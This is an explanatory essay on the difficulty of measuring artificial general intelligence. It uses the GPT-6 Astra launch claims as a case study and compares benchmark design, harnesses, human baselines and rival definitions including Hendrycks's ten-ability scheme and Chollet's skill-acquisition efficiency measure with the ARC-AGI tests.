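# Why It Is Hard to Measure Artificial General Intelligence

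## What an AGI claim asserts and what a test score shows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system with abilities as general as a human's. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing, such as playing chess, however well they do it. Researchers and companies don't agree on a more precise definition, so a system can meet one definition and fail another. The disagreement became public in September 2026, when two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived or was arriving.

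On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning of AGI, and the briefing ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI.

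Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived", in a post that Revell (2026) covered in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The figures in the post were counts of Nvidia processors, with more than 100,000 for training Astra and 400,000 more to come. They do not measure what the model can do. Huang had also said in March that AGI was already here, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) quotes Brockman's reply to the September post, which said that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Neither executive gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

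The strongest test result that week came from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of tests meant to track the gap between current AI and AGI. Astra solved nearly everything in the latest test under one of ARC Prize's two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone, but it repeats what the organisation said when it launched the test, that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It adds that ARC Prize does not claim Astra is AGI.

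### How a score comes about

A model, such as Astra, is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers using a large amount of text and other data, until the program built on them can continue a passage, answer a question or choose the next click on a screen.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0, for example, measures how well a model can operate a computer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on it at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These results can be compared because both models faced the same benchmark, but they don't show how either model compares with people unless people have also been given the tasks. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them.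 OpenAI says Astra has reached this point on ARC-AGI-3 and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player, human or machine, has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize scores players on how many actions they take as well as whether they succeed, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience.

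Any such test loses its value if the system has seen the answers. In a held-out test, the testers keep the items from developers so that nobody can train a system on them. Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, get into the training data. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing general ability, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for held-out tasks and an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. They note that many of the good benchmarks now in use are fully public, and they do not think existing benchmarks are enough to evaluate AI systems' cognitive abilities reliably.

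Testers always run a model inside other software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model its task and instructions, and may supply tools, a place to keep notes, or a way to call other AI systems. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because the components are becoming hard to separate. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Brockman doesn't see this as a problem. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he treats it as a detail whether a system remembers through its trained numbers or a scratchpad, so long as it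 learns and adapts as one would expect a real AI to do.

The last ingredient is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Astra, at its highest effort setting and with the more generous harness, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. Burnell and colleagues would instead recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same instructions and access to tools as the AI system. Both baselines are reasonable, and a system could be above one and below the other.

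### The claim written out

"AGI has arrived" mentions none of these ingredients. A full statement would have to, and would look something like this:

> System S, trained on data D and run with harness B, does at least as well as a share q of human group H on tasks drawn from universe U with weights w.

The notation is only a bookkeeping device, and the field has no standard one. The task universe U is the whole set of tasks that the claim is about, including all those that no benchmark contains. The weights w say how much each task counts. Write s(t) for the system's score on task t and h(t) for the score of a person h. Then the claim is that, for at least a share q of the people in H,

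Σ w(t) · s(t) ≥ Σ w(t) · h(t),

where both sums run over the tasks in U. Setting q at 0.5 asks the system to match the median person in the group, and setting it at 0.99 asks it to match nearly everyone.

The choice of weights can determine whether a system outscores the median person, even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose U holds two kinds of task. The system scores 95 on the first and 40 on the second, while the median person scores 70 on both. If the first kind carries 80% of the weight, the system's total is 84, which is above the median person's 70. With equal weights, its total is 67.5, which is below it.

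Sums also allow a great strength to make up for a great weakness, which may not be what "general" should mean. A stricter version of the claim requires the inequality to hold for each kind of task separately. Burnell and colleagues take this approach. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare the system's score on each with the range of human scores. On their account, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, because no practical sample of people captures everything that humans can do.

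Huang's post specifies only S. Brockman's reply does not specify even S, because it offers a choice of three models. ARC Prize's result is far more specific but still leaves out much of the full claim.

| Term | What the ARC-AGI-3 result fixes | What "Astra is AGI" would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Task universe U and weights w | Turn-based games with closed, fixed rules | The full range of tasks meant, and how much each counts |
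| Training data D | Only that the headline score comes from games outside the public set | Enough knowledge of the training to tell ability from practice |
| Harness B | Two harnesses, each with its own score | A rule for which help belongs to the system |
| Human group H and share q | About 500 members of the public, and the median of those who completed each level | The people the system has to match, and how many of them |

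These four rows are the terms that AGI claims usually leave open: which tasks count, what the system was trained on, where the system begins and ends, and which humans are the comparison. ARC Prize is unusually careful about the last two. Training data is harder to establish because the developer holds the information. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's internal details. Outsiders know roughly how many processors the training took, and ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* gives April 30, 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. A tester could not determine from either fact whether Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games.

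The choice of tasks alone can change how much a model appears to have improved. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result appeared to show a large improvement, but its score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, was 61, the same as its predecessor's. The two results summarise different sets of tasks, and a model can improve enormously on one set without raising its average on another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* therefore seems to go too far in reporting the Index score as contradicting OpenAI's results.

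### From the score to the ability

Suppose a learner driver finds out which roads the local examiner uses, practises them until every turn is automatic, and passes the test. The pass accurately records how the learner drove for that half hour, but it is weak evidence of how well the learner drives on roads in general, which is what the licensing authority wanted to know. A second learner who earned the same mark without ever having seen the route would have given much better evidence. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. To judge it, one has to know how the candidate prepared and how far the test route resembles other roads, as well as the mark.

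Burnell and colleagues describe the corresponding faults in AI testing. A set of tasks may not isolate the ability it is meant to measure, or contamination may have raised the scores. Either fault can make a result misleading even when it is exactly reproducible.

ARC-AGI-3 does fairly well by this standard, within its limits. ARC Prize wants to measure learning, so it uses unfamiliar games and counts actions. It also examined how Astra played. The notes Astra carried forward recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand it devised for each game, which is better evidence that it was working out the mechanics than its percentage score alone. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating humans from machines even after machines could finish the games, but Astra's result contradicted this. The result doesn't show how well Astra can learn outside these games. ARC Prize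 defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it acknowledges that its games are closed and deterministic, unlike the open-ended world. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under its standard harness, but a system could do so and still be unable to learn many other things.

### How the term came to mean several things

Definitions of artificial general intelligence have left terms open from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper, for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over nearly any part of an operation that would otherwise need "a human intelligence". In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Burnell and colleagues, who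 recount this history, quote a different requirement from the book, which was published in 2007 under the names of Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. It requires that a system be able to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Gubrud's definition covers operations that need human intelligence, OpenAI's covers paid work, presumably weighted by its value, and the 2007 wording is mainly about how the tasks relate to what the system already knew. None of the three specifies which humans the system should be compared with.

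According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a small group of researchers first championed the term during a lean period for the field, and its meaning changed as business leaders took it up. Many people now use it for machines that far surpass humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objects that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years before Astra. Joscha Bach, another early proponent of the term, thinks that today's systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not have to read the entire internet first. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days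 before the Astra launch.

These disputes involve three views of what would show AGI. The first is that a system is AGI if it performs well enough over a broad enough range of tasks, however it acquired the ability. People who hold this view need to specify the tasks, the weights and the humans, but the training data matters less to them. The second is that a system should be judged by how efficiently it acquires new skills. This makes the training data central, because a high score on practised material is then poor evidence of intelligence, whatever its economic value. The third is that no test can certify AGI, because any test covers a limited set of tasks under conditions that somebody chose. Defenders of all three views could accept every number that OpenAI and ARC Prize published about Astra and still disagree about the four open terms.

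## The view that broad enough performance is AGI

People usually judge each other's intelligence by performance. An employer looks at a candidate's work and an examiner reads a student's answers, and neither inspects the person's brain or counts the hours of study. Those who hold that broad enough performance is AGI judge machines the same way, regardless of how the machines work inside. They still have to specify how broad and how good the performance must be.

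### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that large language models already qualify as AGI. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but reply that people can recognise clear cases without one, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

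Their central argument is about the standards that critics set. Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, lists four things they think general intelligence does not require: perfect performance, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking, and abilities beyond the human range. The argument is strongest on perfection and mastery. Individual humans are the standard example of general intelligence, yet all of them make mistakes and are ignorant of most subjects. No person who has ever lived could pass a test that required perfection or universal mastery, so it can't be the right test for a machine.

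Chen and colleagues sort positive evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty. The lowest is roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is human. Johnson notes that in a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle tier requires expert performance, such as gold-medal results at an olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that few humans reach the highest. Models have since made progress on original research too. OpenAI reports on its launch page that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best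 earlier bound was 240.

Chen and colleagues answer other objections with the same comparison to people. Models assert falsehoods, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models wait for a prompt, but an oracle that answered accurately only when asked would still be intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one. Anyone who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns will reject this last comparison.

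The comparison with individuals works well against demands that no person could meet, but less well against those that almost everyone meets. Nobody knows every science, but nearly every adult can remember yesterday's conversation, and the comparison is no reason to excuse a system that can't. Daniel Story made a related complaint in the discussion at Daily Nous, objecting that general intelligence is defined by what humans can do, yet critics who point to human tasks involving the body are accused of bias.

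The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle pass any test conducted by keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but thinks its size doesn't matter to the argument. If something unintelligent can produce the right outputs, then how a system produces them is relevant evidence. A defender of the performance view can accept this and still argue that behaviour across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks could be very good evidence of intelligence in any machine small enough to build, although it does not define intelligence. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that a far smaller unintelligent system can give mostly good outputs, but this assumes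 that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that much of the case for AGI rests on benchmarks, which test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. To answer him, a defender of the view has to say which abilities the tests must cover and how well a system has to do on each.

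### Separate scales for breadth and depth

Google DeepMind made an early attempt to measure AGI in 2023 with Levels of AGI, a framework by Morris and colleagues. It resembles the numbered levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and it rates what a system can do regardless of how it does it. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the framework has two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The ability to act in the physical world adds to a system's generality, but the framework does not require it.

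In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe a "Competent" general system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "Expert" system performs at the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging" is the level below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is rated Virtuoso but narrow, while the leading systems of about 2024 were general but only Emerging. Under this scheme, anyone who announces AGI still has to specify its level.

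The framework is less useful for measuring breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Measuring performance on "most tasks" also requires a list of tasks, which Levels of AGI does not supply. In the notation of the full AGI claim, the levels specify the share q but not the universe U.

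### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the proficiency of its thinking. To make this measurable, the paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Researchers gave people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together the tests on which the same people tend to do well.

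The resulting theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. They say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

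Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The table gives examples of the tests and the points out of ten that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned for each ability.

| Ability | Examples of how testers assess it | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in US Advanced Placement exams; questions about everyday physics, current affairs and popular culture | 8 | 9 |
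| Reading and writing | Finding a missing letter; answering questions on a long document; essays; proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from basic arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles; pattern puzzles; working out what another person believes; planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeating and rearranging short lists; comparing sounds; answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
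| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or a procedure in a later session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in 60 seconds; answering factual questions without inventing answers | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images; spotting an impossible event in a video; rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; judging rhymes; conversing naturally; keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
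| Speed | Reading, copying text, simple sums and reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tests have explicit pass marks. To measure induction, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a grid of shapes. They present the puzzles both in words and as pictures. In each form, a result below the human median gets no points, a result from the 50th up to the 90th percentile gets one, and a higher result gets two. GPT-5 scored two of the four possible points. To test long-term storage, a tester might introduce several fictional people and then ask about them in a new session, after the system has been through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Neither model scored a point on any test of this kind.

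People apply the definition by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's memory would be hard to grade. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work after the context has filled. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that make up for a missing ability, such as relying on a huge context in place of long-term memory, and they warn against mistaking these for real breadth. Graders would have to decide whether Astra's notes are memory or another contortion, and that decision could change its total by several points.

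Fixing the ten abilities in advance prevents anyone from choosing abilities that favor a system after seeing its results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, rates the scheme highly for this. But the audit also notes that the definition treats breadth as coverage of the ten domains and does not require a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions.

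### Averages and disabling gaps

A system could score 90% on this scale with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, liken the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes calculating the total so that strengths no longer fully make up for weaknesses. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning requires working memory and learning requires durable storage. A severe weakness should therefore lower the whole score.

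Fourati replaces the average with the generalised mean,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities and p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together, and as p goes towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58%, a point above its current published total, to 24%.

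The direction of the correction is persuasive, but the exact figures are fragile. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, which makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other nine scores. To avoid this, Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16%. Substituting 1% would have given about 39%, so the result depends heavily on a number chosen for computational stability. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests aren't directly comparable.

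Another remedy is to stop averaging across abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes setting a threshold for each family of abilities and comparing it with the system's worst result in that family. A system reaches a level only if it passes every threshold.

Burnell and colleagues don't calculate an overall total either. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. They then plot a profile showing the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. Each result also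 needs a margin of error, because a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

A profile shows where a system is weak but not how much the weakness matters. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work. The profiles they present are of hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in the available tests, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet draw a complete profile of Astra from existing benchmarks.

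The *Nature* comment's reasoning suggests a blunter reply, that a mind can have a disabling gap and still be generally intelligent. David Duffy, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, compared the memory failures of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that leaves people unable to form new memories. Duffy does not think that such deficits deprive anyone of general intelligence. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't support the claim that a system matches a typical adult, because a person with Korsakoff's syndrome does not match a typical adult's memory either.

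### Human tests and machine abilities

Tests made for people rely on facts about people that may not hold for an AI. Asking someone to repeat a short list of words measures working memory because a person can hold only a few items in mind. A language model that receives the list as text can refer back to it, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned full marks for textual working memory. Drawing raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that an AI generates an image by direct computation, while a person often needs tools to show a complicated mental image. They keep the task as a proxy for turning abstract ideas into pictures.

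The larger difficulty is that abilities cannot be observed directly. *AI Evaluation* (2014), which already considered the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory for machines, treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs. Psychologists infer these constructs from how people's scores on different tests vary together. People who do well on reasoning puzzles, for instance, will probably do well on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this correlation may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. They also cite 2024 studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing used in training. Scores could therefore rise together from one model to the next because developers used more computing to train the later one, even if the scores do not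 reflect a common ability of the kind psychologists infer in people.

The two lists of ten also divide cognitive abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A faster chip could therefore raise a system's score on the Hendrycks scheme without changing its profile on the Burnell one. Burnell and colleagues also treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across knowledge, vision and reasoning.

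Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish and is neutral about how. If a system can recount a story two days after reading it, it has remembered the story, whatever the mechanism. The human categories then serve as a checklist of things people can do, and the tester need not assume that machines have the same underlying faculties. This is a good answer for any task that has been tested, but it weakens the inference from those tasks to others, and that inference is a large part of what makes mental tests useful for people. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart.

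### Testing the work itself

The economic definition in OpenAI's charter involves no mental tests. It requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is more demanding than matching one well-educated adult because such work includes the specialised skills of many professions. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude such skills. They describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues likewise regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of it.

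OpenAI's own measure of valuable work is GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at release won or tied just under half of these comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But each task comes with its instructions and materials, so the benchmark leaves out much of what a job involves, including finding out what a client wants.

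The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI systems on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at release succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, while leading systems scored nearly 50% on GDPval, another test of economically valuable work, within the same two months. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the systems of late 2026. Burnell and colleagues cite both benchmarks as examples of real-world testing that complements cognitive tests and can help to predict economic effects.

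Some later results on GDPval tasks do not compare models with people. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the work of two models. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1785. Elo ratings rank competitors by their results against one another, so this one shows that GPT-5.5 did better than the other models, but not whether any of them outperforms a professional.

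OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives no GDPval result, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also notes. The page's table of professional tasks compares Astra only with other AI models. On AutomationBench, for example, Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. The missing GDPval result is not evidence that Astra did badly, and TechRepublic agrees that it does not invalidate the other scores. But these comparisons can't show that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

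## The view that learning new skills efficiently is what counts

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, thought it made no difference whether a chess master took ten years or one to reach a given strength. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, whose tests grew out of his argument.

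Chollet also uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, using a general ability that could also have been used to learn other things. We can't infer the same from a chess program's strength, because its engineers may have built in knowledge of the game or supplied as much training data as it needed. Both methods make the program better at chess without making it better at learning anything else. Chollet concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

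Chollet also uses this argument to answer the common complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something. He says people who make this complaint confuse the programmers' intelligence with the program it produced.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want a system only for a task specified in advance. A hospital that wants software to read one kind of scan has little reason to care how the software learned. Efficiency matters when a system has to cope with situations that its makers did not foresee. A supporter of the performance view could reply that developers will keep training systems in new skills until there are few useful tasks they cannot do. ARC Prize addresses this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on its latest test, which argues that current models can automate work only in fields where they have enough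 knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly, as in much of programming. Someone then has to pay for the data and the checking in each new field. ARC Prize contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge of a field. That overstates the difference, since a doctor reasons better about medicine than about bridges, but people do learn unfamiliar work without first being given thousands of graded examples.

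### The measure in symbols

Chollet's formal measure divides how far a system had to generalise by how much it was given. In simplified form,

I = average, over the tasks T in the scope, of GD(T) / [P(T) + E(T)].

Here GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The scope is the stated set of tasks on which the system's intelligence is judged, and it plays the same part as the task universe U in the full AGI claim. A task contributes only if the system reaches a required level of skill on it. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and allows for the different courses of training that would bring the system to that level.

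Chollet defines the three quantities as amounts of information, using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training starts. Experience is the share that the training data supplies, counting at each step only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so recipes add nothing to a system's experience of chess. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again each time it reappears, so a slow learner's experience can exceed 1.

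Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is 0 when that program already solves the real task, and close to 1 when the training examples contain almost no information about what the system will face.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and end up winning equally often. Each starts with a tenth of what the game requires, so P = 0.1 for both. System A plays a few games, which give it E = 0.3 and leave 60% of the solution open. Its value for this task is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. System B plays thousands of games that cover most possible situations, which give it E = 1.4 and leave only 30% of the solution open. Its value is 0.3 / (0.1 + 1.4) = 0.2. A tournament would rank the systems as equals, but Chollet's measure puts A far ahead. The extra practice lowers B's value in two ways,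 because it increases the denominator and reduces the numerator. If the practice games had covered every possible situation, B's value would be zero.

Nobody can calculate this number for a current model. A tester can choose the scope and the required skill, and measure the model's skill. But generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all depend on algorithmic complexity, which no general procedure can compute. A researcher can find a short program for a task but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Even a rough estimate of experience would require the training data, which developers of the leading models do not publish, and a way to work out how much of it is relevant to each task.

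Whether a language model's training data counts as experience or as priors depends on when training is said to start. The data is experience if training starts before the model has read anything, and part of the model's priors if training starts when the test begins. Both terms are in the denominator, so the data counts against the model either way.

### Puzzles in place of the measure

Chollet's paper introduced a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving every object as if gravity were pulling on it. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

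The puzzles are designed to hold the terms of the formula roughly constant. To equalise priors, Chollet made puzzles that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the understanding of objects and basic geometry that people have from very early in life. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of examples, which keeps experience low. Each also has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next, which keeps generalisation difficulty high. Under these conditions, a plain percentage score can stand in for the measure.

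But the designers control only what a solver sees during the test, not what it saw beforehand. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards. Its developers trained it only on ARC puzzles and variations of them. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, a score similar to those of far larger models trained on much of the internet. The formula doesn't easily settle whether the small model learned more efficiently. The model seems to have reached equal skill with less experience, but only relevant experience counts, and nearly everything it saw was relevant. Its developers had also built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it, which is a form of prior knowledge. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, it solved about 17%.

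Built-in knowledge can also produce some skill. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with hand-written detectors for core knowledge and no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning or rules applied in sequence. ARC Prize had more than 400 people without training try the puzzles to make sure that people can solve all of them. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

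ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles that come with examples with games in which a player gets evidence only by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell on a 64-by-64 grid. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green meaning "go".

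They also used a rough version of Chollet's mathematics to check that the games differed from one another. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. To rule out luck, they ran random play for a million steps and required that it never beat any level after the first.

The games come closer to the formula than the puzzles did because their score counts actions, which are a crude measure of experience. ARC Prize deliberately uses the number of actions to represent data, time, computing and risk together. It is a better proxy for some of these than for others, since a model can do any amount of computing between two moves without taking an action.

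### How fast each version fell

It took about five years for a system to score highly on ARC-AGI-1. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Much of that year's progress came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its own parameters while it works on a puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 87.5% at its most expensive setting.

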